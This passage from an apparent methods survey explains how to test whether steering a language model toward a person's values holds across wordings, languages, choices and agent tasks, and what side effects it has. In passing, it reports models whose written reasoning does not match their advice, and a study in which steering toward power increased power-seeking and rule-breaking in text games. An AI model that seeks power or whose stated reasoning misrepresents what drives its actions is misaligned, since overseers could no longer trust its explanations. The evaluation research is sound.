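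A test of fidelity to individuals needs a sample of people who have each answered many questions on the subjects that matter for the intended use. The tester should keep the test questions and close rewordings of them out of the prompt, then take these steps:

1. Score several baselines alongside the full persona: the item mean from other people's answers, a prompt with demographics only and a prompt with no persona. For exact-match scoring, replace the item mean with the most common answer.
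2. Ask at least some of the people the same questions again a few weeks later, and report how much of the gap between the best impersonal baseline and the retest the model closes.
3. Calculate the correlation across people for each item, then average the results. With 100 people, the standard error for one item is about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.2 on a single question is weak evidence.
4. Reassign the predictions to other people at random many times and recalculate the score. If it hardly falls, the model is not using information about the individual.
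5. Report results separately by topic, and for people with low, middling and high answers.

Reassigning predictions only among people with the same demographics makes the fourth check stricter. If the score stays about the same after the reassignment, the persona adds little beyond the group-level stereotypes that a demographic label can produce.

The retest is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit. People's earlier answers also contain noise, so a model could in principle predict their next answers better than those earlier answers do. In Twin-2K-500, deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.612, so predicting later answers from earlier ones would give a de-meaned $R^2$ of about 37%. Predicting them from perfect knowledge of people's stable views would give 61%.

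A developer checking an assistant for a single user can't calculate correlations across people. If a survey has published average answers to the same questions, the developer can subtract those averages from both the user's and the model's answers, then correlate the deviations across questions. A stable result requires dozens of questions, and they should include some on which the user disagrees with people who are otherwise like them.

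## Testing whether steered values hold across wordings, topics and languages

A steered model may match a person's answers to one set of questions but not when the questions are reworded. If the person supports a congestion charge, the model should support it whether the user writes "charge" or "fee", and in Spanish as well as in English. A tester who uses one wording in one language can't tell a steered value from a reaction to particular words. Such tests are common. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) doesn't estimate how much its results vary between runs or paraphrases, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses only English prompts to simulate people from 28 countries.

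### Inconsistency and sensitivity to context

Some changes in a model's answers are reasonable. A person can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalizing it. An unsteered model asked a question in Japanese may also reasonably guess that the user lives in Japan. But if the prompt tells the model to answer as a retired Catholic from Ohio, the language of the question gives no further information about that person's views. Steered answers should therefore usually vary less with language than default answers do.

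A steered model's answer should change between versions of a question only if the target's own answer would. When that is unclear, testers can split a group of people at random and ask each half one version. If people's agreement differs by 3 points between the versions and the model's differs by 20, the model is inconsistent. The model can also fail by giving the same answer to both versions when people's agreement differs by 15 points, because it then doesn't reflect a difference that matters to them.

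### A score for four paraphrases

A simple consistency score uses the average distance between the answers and their mean. If $p_i$ is the model's rate of agreement on paraphrase $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $n$ paraphrases, then

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{0.5\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i - \bar{p}\rvert$$

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if half the paraphrases get 100% agreement and the other half get none. Suppose a tester steers a model toward a supporter of congestion charges and asks whether the city should adopt one:

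| Wording | Default | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charge drivers to enter the centre" | 52% | 80% | +28 |
| "introduce a fee for driving into the centre" | 48% | 76% | +28 |
| "make drivers pay to enter the centre" | 56% | 84% | +28 |
| "punish drivers for entering the centre" | 12% | 40% | +28 |

The steered answers average 70% and differ from that average by 10, 6, 14 and 30 points, or 15 on average. The score is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.70$. Without the fourth wording, which isn't a true paraphrase because it adds a judgement, the score would be about 0.95.

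The last column shows why the tester should also check whether steering changes answers consistently. Steering had the same effect under every wording, so the variation comes from how the model responds to the wording itself. A user who writes "punish" will still get an answer far from the target's view. The tester should also report a measure of fidelity with the consistency score, because a model that always answers 50%, regardless of steering, is perfectly consistent.

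*RoParQ* (2025) applies the same idea to questions with correct answers. Its score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation across paraphrases, so it rises by one point each time the variation halves.

### Moore and colleagues' test of consistency

The best-known study of consistency in value questions is *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* by Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024). They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions, counting translations, on over 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question, different questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and languages.

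Their measure finds the distribution $C^*$ that is closest on average to all the answers, then averages the distance from it. The distance comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $KL(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average, over answers drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $P$ to its probability under $M$. Moore and colleagues give a maximum of about 0.46 for two options, which matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, so comparing results with theirs requires taking the root.

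The models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent. On questions about the same American topic, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. The human figure is probably too high, because people could answer only yes or no, while the researchers scored models on probabilities. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, and somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice.

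Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some of the euthanasia score may be reasonable, since the questions asked both whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether people could misuse a law allowing it. Someone can say yes to both, but the scoring counts the first yes as support and the second as opposition.

The pretrained version of Llama 3 was more consistent across topics, at 0.12. This may only reflect the even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in pretrained models.

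### Steering with a single value word

Moore and colleagues also tested whether naming a Schwartz value steers a model toward it. They showed the model short portraits from Schwartz's questionnaire, such as a person who likes to think up new ideas, and asked whether the person was like it. They then added an instruction to answer according to a named value. In this example, naming "self-direction" should change the answer more than naming an unrelated value such as "universalism". They ranked the relevant value's effect against those of the other values, from 0 (weakest) to 11 (strongest). Unrelated values often changed the answer more than the relevant one, and no model did much better than chance in any language tested.

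They concluded that the models weren't steerable to these values, but a model could fail this test while behaving sensibly. Suppose it already assigns a 95% probability to the answer that the creative person is like it. The word "self-direction" can raise that probability by at most 5 points, while "conformity", an opposed value, ought to reverse the answer and so have a much larger effect. A better test would check whether each word moves the answer in the direction that Schwartz's circle predicts.

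Newer work suggests that fuller descriptions of a value steer models, as they did for most models in *VALUEFLOW*. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* collected activations from Qwen 2.5 7B using English prompts that named and defined a value, then used them to steer the same model in five languages. The target value's questionnaire score rose in every language, from 1.49 points in Chinese to 2.71 in Spanish on a six-point scale. The researchers used the same questionnaire to choose which layer to steer, so these gains probably overstate the effect. In free-form answers, the average gain was 1.04 points on a ten-point scale. Neither study compares the relevant value word with unrelated words, so it remains open whether one word is enough to steer a newer model.

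### When a stance spreads to other topics

Consistency across topics can also mean that steering went further than the tester wanted. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on right-leaning answers about one of six topics, then asked about the other five. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left (−1) or right (+1), and the average was the model's stance $S$. The spread to the untrained topics is

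$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(S_i^{\text{tuned}} - S_i^{\text{default}}\right)^2}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, $R$ ranged from 0.50 after training on gender to 0.85 after training on crime. A shift of 0.50 in one topic's stance means that, on balance, a quarter of the answers switched sides.

The researchers then looked for neurons whose activity differed between left-trained and right-trained versions on every topic, and froze them during training. Freezing about 5% of neurons lowered Llama's average $R$ from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons didn't. This is a drop of 0.21 on the scale, or a third of the original spread, though the researchers describe it as about 20%.

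The test may exaggerate the spread. The prompt specified "a leaning perspective" but not its direction, and the judge had no neutral label, so a slight tilt in a balanced answer counted as a full change of side. The models are also small.

Whether a shift on other topics is an error depends on the target. A model steered toward a typical conservative should move on several topics, but a model steered toward one person's view of crime should not adopt a whole party's platform. Researchers can estimate the expected shift from survey data. If people with the target's view on crime are 10 points more conservative than average on immigration, the steered model should differ by about that much.

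### Loaded words and premises

Real users rarely phrase political questions neutrally. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other pairs contained opposing premises, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services and that it contributes to growth.

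On a five-point scale, the terms shifted the models' average stance by 0.74 points and the premises shifted it by 1.14. Changing the terms made seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs and three closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. In free text, the open-weight models switched sides in 7.8% to 20.5% of pairs, depending on which model judged the answers.

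These shifts are large compared with the effect of an explicit political label. When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, the gap in stance between the two ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points. Because the label described the user rather than a persona for the model to adopt, the gap doesn't directly measure steering. Still, if a tester writes the prompts for each political condition in that side's vocabulary, the wording alone could produce much of the apparent steering.

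A premise effect is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a term effect, because the multiple-choice premise questions tested agreement with different statements. Someone can consistently believe both that immigration strains services and that it helps the economy. Even the paired terms aren't exact synonyms, because "illegal" carries a judgement. Testers should therefore keep loaded versions out of the set of paraphrases and report their effect separately.

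### Languages, and errors in translation

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as by limiting privacy after a hurricane. The scenarios were machine-translated into seven languages. Models explained whether the government's action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 for strong rejection to 5 for strong endorsement. Without steering, most models endorsed the restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

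One steering prompt made the model "a staunch defender of individual rights" and the other made it a defender of government authority. The steerability score is the difference in average endorsement between the most and least favourable conditions, which in practice are these two prompts, so it can run from 0 to 4. Of English, Romanian and Chinese, English had the highest average score, at 3.10. Gemma 3 27B was highly steerable in all three. Claude Sonnet 4 was instead hardest to steer in English, where its endorsement reached only 2.4 under the government prompt. Its answers covered a much wider range in Romanian and Chinese, which an English-only audit would have missed. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages.

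Translation errors are another possible explanation. The researchers translated the scenarios back into English and found them very similar to the originals, but this check can miss a word with two meanings. In their published hurricane example, the storm leaves much of the country "without power". The Chinese version uses 权力, which means authority rather than electricity but still translates back as "power". It therefore describes a country without a functioning government, where a reader might well accept more government control. The Romanian version changes the claim that monitoring deters crime to the claim that it causes crime, which weakens the government's case.

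Two faulty examples aren't enough to tell how much of the overall pattern comes from translation. They also don't easily explain Claude's result, because every model received the same translations and most were easier to steer in English. The errors matter more for the differences in default endorsement, because a translation that changes the scenario could shift every model's endorsement in the same direction.

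Studies with better translations find smaller differences in steering between languages. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language students check translated dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values. Their activation method raised all four models' scores in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian, and the choice of model mattered more than the language. Mistral 7B gained about eleven times as much in Chinese as in Russian, but its default score was lowest in Chinese and highest in Russian. This may explain much of the difference, because the Chinese score had more room to rise.

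Human checks of paraphrases are just as necessary. In Moore and colleagues' non-English data, annotators judged that only 69% of the paraphrase sets contained questions with the same meaning. Some of the inconsistency in models' non-English answers may therefore come from differences in what the questions mean.

### A design that separates the causes

A crossed design tests every steering condition with every question, paraphrase and language. For example, three conditions (a default and two opposed targets), 30 questions (five on each of six topics), four paraphrases and three languages give 3 × 30 × 4 × 3 = 1,080 prompts. Sampling each prompt ten times gives 10,800 answers. Each prompt should start a new conversation, and the order of any answer options should vary in the same way in every condition. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applies the same principle to personas by using identical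 profiles in Lithuanian and English, so differences between the sampled people can't explain differences between the two languages' results.

The tester then divides the variation in the answers among its sources. Each share is an $\eta^2$, the measure that Chen and colleagues used for group membership, and comes from the sum of squared differences between the answers and their overall average. A small invented example has two targets and two languages:

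| | Steered to A | Steered to B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% agree | 20% agree | 60 points |
| Chinese | 60% agree | 40% agree | 20 points |

The average is 50% overall and in each language, so language has no effect of its own. Steering moves the average 20 points up or down, which contributes $4 \times 20^2 = 1{,}600$ to the sum of squares. The remaining 10 points in each cell contribute $4 \times 10^2 = 400$. Steering therefore accounts for 80% of the variation, language for 0%, and their *interaction*, or how much the effect of steering differs by language, for 20%. A tester who left out the interaction would report that language made no difference, even though steering was three times as strong in English.

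In the full design, the tester should report how much of the variation in answers comes from each factor alone and how much comes from the interaction of steering with paraphrase, topic and language. Variation from topic alone doesn't indicate inconsistency, since people also answer different questions differently. Steering may also reasonably have more effect on topics where the two targets disagree more, so the tester should compare the gap between the steered answers on each topic with the gap between the human answers. Because each paraphrase belongs to one question, the analysis needs a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much answers vary between paraphrases of the same question. Repeated samples show how much of the remaining variation is random.

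The nearest published figures come from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. In open-weight models, the user's stated ideology had a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.124 to 0.370, while race, gender, age and education each had at most 0.019. Partial $\eta^2$ excludes variation due to the other factors from the denominator, so these values are not shares of the same total.

Shares also depend on the conditions the tester chose. More extreme targets raise the share for steering, and loaded wordings raise the share for paraphrase, so testers should report the gap in each language beside the shares. Yang and colleagues measure steering against the unsteered model in the same language, then divide the average effect in four other languages by the effect in English. A ratio of 1 means the effect carries over fully. In the invented example, the same calculation on the gaps gives 0.33 for Chinese. Listing the ratio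 for each language is safer than averaging, which could hide a language where steering fails.

To separate the effect of language from the effect of translation, the tester can commission two independent translations of each question and have bilingual readers compare them with the original. If the model's answers differ as much between two Chinese translations as between the Chinese and English versions, the test has not shown an effect of language.

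## Testing choices as well as stated views

A steered model can give the same answer to a question in every wording and language and still not act on it. Someone who steers an assistant toward frugality usually wants it to give frugal advice and make frugal purchases, as well as endorse frugality on a questionnaire. Psychologists call the difference between people's stated values and their behaviour the *value-action gap*, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models.

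### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Example for a model steered toward frugality |
|---|---|
| Self-report | It rates how important saving money is |
| Choice between described actions | It picks between repairing an old phone and buying a new one |
| Advice or dialogue | It replies to a user who is tempted by a new phone |
| Action in a task | It controls a browser and buys a phone |

The tests in the lower rows are closer to real use but harder to interpret. The tester has to decide which phone counts as a frugal choice, and an agent may buy the wrong one because it couldn't use the website.

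Some studies measure the gap between stated views and choices in unsteered models and others in steered ones, and they support different conclusions. A gap in an unsteered model means that a questionnaire is a poor guide to its default choices, not that steering fails. Suppose a model gives frugal answers 60% of the time and makes frugal choices 40% of the time, and steering raises both by 20 points. The gap is still 20 points, but steering has changed the model's choices as much as its answers. A test of steering therefore needs to measure both stated views and choices, with and without steering.

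### Gaps in unsteered models

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, built a test called ValueActionLens from 56 values in Schwartz's theory, such as equality and social power. They placed each value in 132 scenarios, one for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics such as health and religion. For every value and scenario, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions. In the first task, the tested model states how much it agrees with the value in that scenario. In the second, it picks one of the two actions.

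The test has three measures. *Alignment distance* is the absolute difference between the two answers on a common scale, and *alignment ranking* sorts the 56 values by that distance. *Alignment rate* reduces each answer to accepting or rejecting the value, then calculates an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + M}$$

$B$ is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value in both tasks, and $M$ is the number in which its responses to the two tasks differ. The paper gives the number of models as six in some places, but its results cover seven. Average rates ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen and colleagues estimate that guessing would score about 0.3.

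These rates make the gap look larger than it is, because the formula ignores the many cases in which a model accepts the value both times. The models' answers to the two tasks differed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. A model that rejected a random fifth of the values in each task would give different answers in 32%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored so low because its mismatches nearly all went one way. In 1,385 of the 1,421, it rejected a value in words and then picked the action that expressed it.

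The gap between stated views and actions also varied by value and country. GPT-4o-mini's gap was small for most values but large for "independent" and "choosing own goals". "Choosing own goals" had the largest gap of all 56 values in the Philippine scenarios but a small one in the American scenarios. The model's alignment rate was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0.52 for France to 0.30 for Uganda, but GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no clear regional pattern.

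Some mismatches may come from how the actions are worded. In an American scenario about religion, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticize fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them, instead of supporting them in every instance, a choice that a loyal person could also make.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests the advice models give rather than their multiple-choice answers. Its framework, VALDI, contains 4,941 dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot, with no explicit mention of values. The model first states whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It then replies to the user directly and, in a separate run, after four steps of written reasoning. Two GPT-4.1 models detect which values each text supports or opposes. Their agreement with human annotators was 0.62,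 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two of VALDI's five metrics, an alignment rate and a distance, compare the stated values with the advice. The other three follow values from the reasoning to the reply. *Survival* is the share of values in the reasoning that also appear in the reply, *suppression* is the share that do not, and *emergence* is how often a value missing from the reasoning appears in the reply. The table shows the alignment rate on 500 dilemmas.

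| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the rate for three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues use the term *pseudo-deliberation* for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't align the advice with the model's stated values. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, improved slightly with reasoning, so the result may not hold for current models.

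Leaving a value out of a reply after considering it in the reasoning isn't always a failure. GPT-4o often raised achievement in its reasoning and left it out of its advice, as a person might when they weigh ambition against health and then recommend rest. A short reply also can't express every value the model endorsed, and the alignment rate treats an omitted value as neutral.

Editing GPT-4o's final reply brought it closer to the model's stated values than correcting its reasoning did. An automated editor compared the values in the reply with the stated ones, planned repairs and rewrote the text. Two rounds raised the alignment rate from 0.451 to 0.577. Two rounds of repairs to the reasoning alone raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444, and repairing both gave 0.521. The editor used the same value detector as the final scoring, so some of the gain may come from fitting the edits to that detector.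 However, people who compared the replies blind also judged the edited ones a better match in 65% to 68% of non-tied cases. The same editor could steer a model toward a user's values if it were given those instead of the model's own.

The gap between a model's stated and chosen priorities also depends on which answers the tester allows. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Letting models answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, and excluding those answers from the analysis, raised the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated and chosen priorities from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices were left.

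### Steering a model's choices

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) steered models toward specified moral profiles and scored their decisions. They used 336 questions with chatbot answers, and used human annotations to give each answer a score from 0 to 1 on six moral foundations. The target profile is a list of desired scores, and the correct choice is the answer whose scores are closest to it. Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. Answer A scores 0.83 and 0.67, and answer B scores 0.67 and 0.17. A's distance from the target is $\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.67^2} = 0.69$ and B's is 0.37, so B is correct even though A shows more care.

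Describing the target in the prompt had little effect. Across 60 targets, Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly 55.1% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 54.8%, compared with about 50% for random choices. Prompted models did particularly badly on a target that was low on every foundation, because they tended to choose answers that scored high.

Adams and colleagues did somewhat better with *comparative regression*. The model rates all the answers on each foundation, using five similar rated examples as a guide, and a fixed rule picks the answer whose ratings are closest to the target. Accuracy rose to 58.1% for the small model and 58.9% for the large one. Because the rule picks the answer, this score measures how well the model recognizes values in a text. A developer could use the method to build a system that follows a user's values, but the result doesn't show that the model would follow them without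 the rule.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to steer models by putting each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values in its prompt. A few models then made choices that fitted their ranking better, but many, including the Claude models, made choices that fitted it less well. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), persona prompts clearly changed how models described their own agreeableness and self-regulation. The researchers could tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had been given a persona, but mostly couldn't tell from its behaviour in tasks.

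### Agents that carry out tasks

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave values to four web agents and had them shop, book travel and look for housing on copies of real websites. They analyzed 427 completed runs across 14 tasks. Naming a value often moved an agent away from the first option on the page and toward one that fit the value, such as organic milk for universalism.

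Sometimes an agent's explanation matched the target value but its choice did not. One agent steered toward tradition planned to look for family-owned cafes, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents steered toward frugality consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Frugality was also hard to test because unsteered agents already bought cheap products, choosing headphones at the 9th percentile of price on average. A tester who didn't measure this baseline could mistake default behavior for successful steering.

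Values can also change longer work. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values from one of Schwartz's four broad regions and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. They ran each condition ten times on each of six tasks. One control told the agent that it had no values, and another contained irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers compared scores using Cliff's delta:

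$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Delta is the chance that a run from one condition beats a run from the other, minus the chance that it loses. Against the no-values control, openness to change had a delta of +0.38 and conservation −0.27, while the irrelevant text made no detectable difference. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. The programs also differed in size, complexity and approach.

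This is good evidence that a value statement can change what an agent does. But the statements were partly instructions for how to do the task. The one for openness, for example, told the agent to "prefer the bold transformation" over small safe changes. A single value word might have much less effect. Also, the scores measure how well the programs worked, not how faithfully the agent followed the value.

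Tests of unsteered agents give another reason not to rely on questionnaires. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent uses tools and has to favour one of two values, without being told that they conflict. The priorities of four models differed greatly between multiple-choice and agent-task versions of the same items. An agent's values also shifted with its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so a result from one harness may not apply in another. The values shifted more when the researchers steered the agent with skills, which are packaged instructions that it can load.

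### Whether steering changes more than the wording

Research on activations can help explain why a model's self-reports differ from its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added the same directions to a model's activations while it answered questionnaires and while it played two games of chance. One game involves turning over cards for reward, and the other involves pumping up a balloon that may burst. The researchers counted an effect only if it was far larger than the effects of random directions.

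| Source of the direction | Changed self-report | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions about the game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in the game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |

The game instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and behaviour, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed surface cues such as choosing larger numbers. Directions derived from the model's own choices kept just 7% of their effect in the other game, so they hardly represented a general taste for risk. By combining a direction that changed self-reports with one that changed behaviour, the researchers could make models report more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts. The four models had only 7 to 8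 billion parameters, and each game decision was a single step.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* gives more reason to think that steering can change a model's actions as well as its words. It compares an *intrinsic* direction for each value, taken from a model's ordinary answers, with a *prompted* direction, taken from answers under a prompt that names the value. The two partly overlap. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and rule-breaking, while steering toward benevolence reduced both. The results of the two studies may differ partly because MACHIAVELLI describes its options in words, while the card and balloon games require numerical answers.

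The same research suggests that questionnaires can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. In the tests of Qwen 2.5 7B in five languages, the researchers removed the part of the prompted direction that it shares with the intrinsic direction. The remainder kept 73% of the average effect on questionnaire scores but only half of the effect on free-form answers. Part of what prompting adds is a stronger tendency to follow instructions of any kind, along with words closely tied to the value, such as "success" for achievement. A questionnaire with statements that resemble the prompt is likely to pick up both.

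### The case for each kind of evidence

The main argument for testing choices is that people use assistants for advice and decisions. If a user wants a model to book cheap flights, its bookings matter more than its opinion of thrift. Whether the model has to follow through also matters, because a choice it must carry out has a consequence that describing an action lacks. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty unsteered models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

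Testing stated views has practical advantages over testing choices. A model can complete Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire in minutes, while the coding experiment by Liang and colleagues allowed up to 2,700 hours of agent time. When a model rates how important saving money is, its answer is fairly easy to interpret, but a cheap purchase may reflect thrift, a discount badge or the order of items on the page. Tens of thousands of people have also answered value questionnaires, but matching records of their choices are much rarer.

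People have a value-action gap too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that economists have long found differences between what people say they prefer and what they choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a 40-item Schwartz values questionnaire with choices in scenarios and found only modest agreement between the two, in both people and models.

Whether a gap between a model's stated views and its choices counts as an error depends on what the steering is for. Suppose a woman says she cares deeply about the climate but flies every month. A model simulating her should state her views and still book the flights. An assistant she has asked to help her live by her values should suggest the train. The tester has to decide which of these is the goal before scoring the model's choices.

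### Forty points on a questionnaire, ten in choices

In a hypothetical test, a prompt steers a model toward protecting the environment. The model answers a questionnaire and then picks between a greener and a more convenient option in each of 400 dilemmas. The tester gives the same questions to two groups of people. One group's average questionnaire answers match the model's before steering, and the other group's match the model's after steering.

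| | Agrees with environmental statements | Picks the greener option |
|---|---|---|
| Model by default | 40% | 30% |
| Model after steering | 80% | 40% |
| People with moderate environmental views | 40% | 35% |
| People with strong environmental views | 80% | 47% |

If the answers are independent, the standard error of the 10-point change in choices is about 3.4 points, so the true change is probably between 3 and 17 points. The tester can conclude that the prompt changed the model's stated views a lot and its choices in these dilemmas somewhat.

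Steering moved the model's choices by 10 points, close to the 12-point difference in choices between people whose stated views differ by 40 points. This doesn't mean that only a quarter of the steering reached the model's choices, because a point on the questionnaire and a point in the dilemmas measure different things. After steering, the model is still 7 points short of the people with strong views. Most of that shortfall comes from its default behaviour, since it was already 5 points short of the moderate group before steering.

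The conclusion would change if the people with strong views had picked the greener option 75% of the time. The human difference would be 40 points, and the model would have adopted the group's opinions without most of the group's behaviour. Without human choices for comparison, the tester can report the two changes but can't tell which case applies.

The tester should also report how many dilemmas switched away from the greener option, because the 10-point average can hide them. None of these figures predicts what an agent would do on a travel website with discount badges, so developers of booking agents would have to test that separately.

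## Measuring side effects on reasoning, safety and other values

A model steered toward frugality may book cheaper flights, as intended, but also make more arithmetic mistakes, flatter its user or refuse fewer dangerous requests. The orthogonality score covers only the dimensions in the tester's coordinate system, so changes like these need separate tests.

### Controls

The tester first chooses a set of tests unrelated to the target and uses the same set for every model and steering method. Yang and colleagues tested fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. The tester should fix the set before seeing any results, because with 20 tests and the usual 5% significance threshold, about one test will seem to show a side effect by chance.

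Every version of the model should answer the same questions, because this makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, steering makes 60 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by 3 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions and accuracy near 70%, the standard error would be about 2, and the drop would be hard to tell from noise.

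Comparing a steered model with an unsteered control measures the total change, but doesn't show whether the target caused it. To find that out, the tester also needs a control steered toward something neutral. With prompts, this can be a persona of the same length with no strong traits. With fine-tuning, it can be the same amount of training on unrelated data. For activation steering, Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels on the example texts and then built a direction in the usual way, so that the direction no longer represented the concept.

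In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 personality profiles, including a neutral one with every trait at a moderate level. The models gave fewer unsafe answers when the prompt also contained five harmless sample dialogues. As a neutral control, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B neutral dialogues and no persona. Its rate of unsafe answers was 2.8%, compared with 3.3% for the plain model, so the dialogues themselves explain part of the improvement.

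### Comparing methods at equal success

Side effects usually grow with the strength of steering, so a method can look safe just because it barely steers the model. The table shows four methods that Yang and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B, each at the strength that gave it the best overall score. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the target concept, stayed relevant to the request and read fluently.

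| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference of means lost less relevance than RePS, but it also steered only a third as much. RePS might lose less relevance than difference of means if it were turned down to the same level of steering. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because their methods steered about equally well. In those rows, RePS lost more than four times as much relevance as the other method.

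To compare methods properly, the tester runs each one at several strengths and plots side effects against steering success. If a method lowers accuracy by 2 points when it moves the target score by 20 points, and by 8 when it moves the score by 40, interpolation gives a loss of about 5 points at 30. The tester can then compare that with another method's loss at 30. For prompts, the tester can vary the strength requested.

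Testing steering at only one strength can overstate or understate its side effects. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering caused severe losses of ability, but notes that these may be specific to the one default strength it tested. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), ordinary activation steering made Llama 3.1 8B steadily less useful as strength increased, while a modified method kept the model useful at every strength tested, with only slightly less steering success. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so they depended on the concept and were not a general benefit of disturbing the model slightly.

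Dividing success by side effects can give a high score to a method that has little effect. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports such a ratio for five activation methods. One method had ratios of 7.1 and 8.4 for reducing bias in two models, among the best in the study, but no method closed even 20% of the gap between a model's default bias score and a perfect one. The ratios were high because the side effects were tiny, and they don't show how large the side effects of a greater reduction in bias would be.

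### Spread to other values

Arora and colleagues steered eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters toward 15 values. Most were values people might want in an assistant, such as empathy, honesty, creativity and privacy, but the list also included deception and violence. The researchers used a prompt, preference training or both. Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two answers, and here only the favoured answer expressed the value. The models then wrote 6,360 texts on political issues, and another model listed the values in each text.

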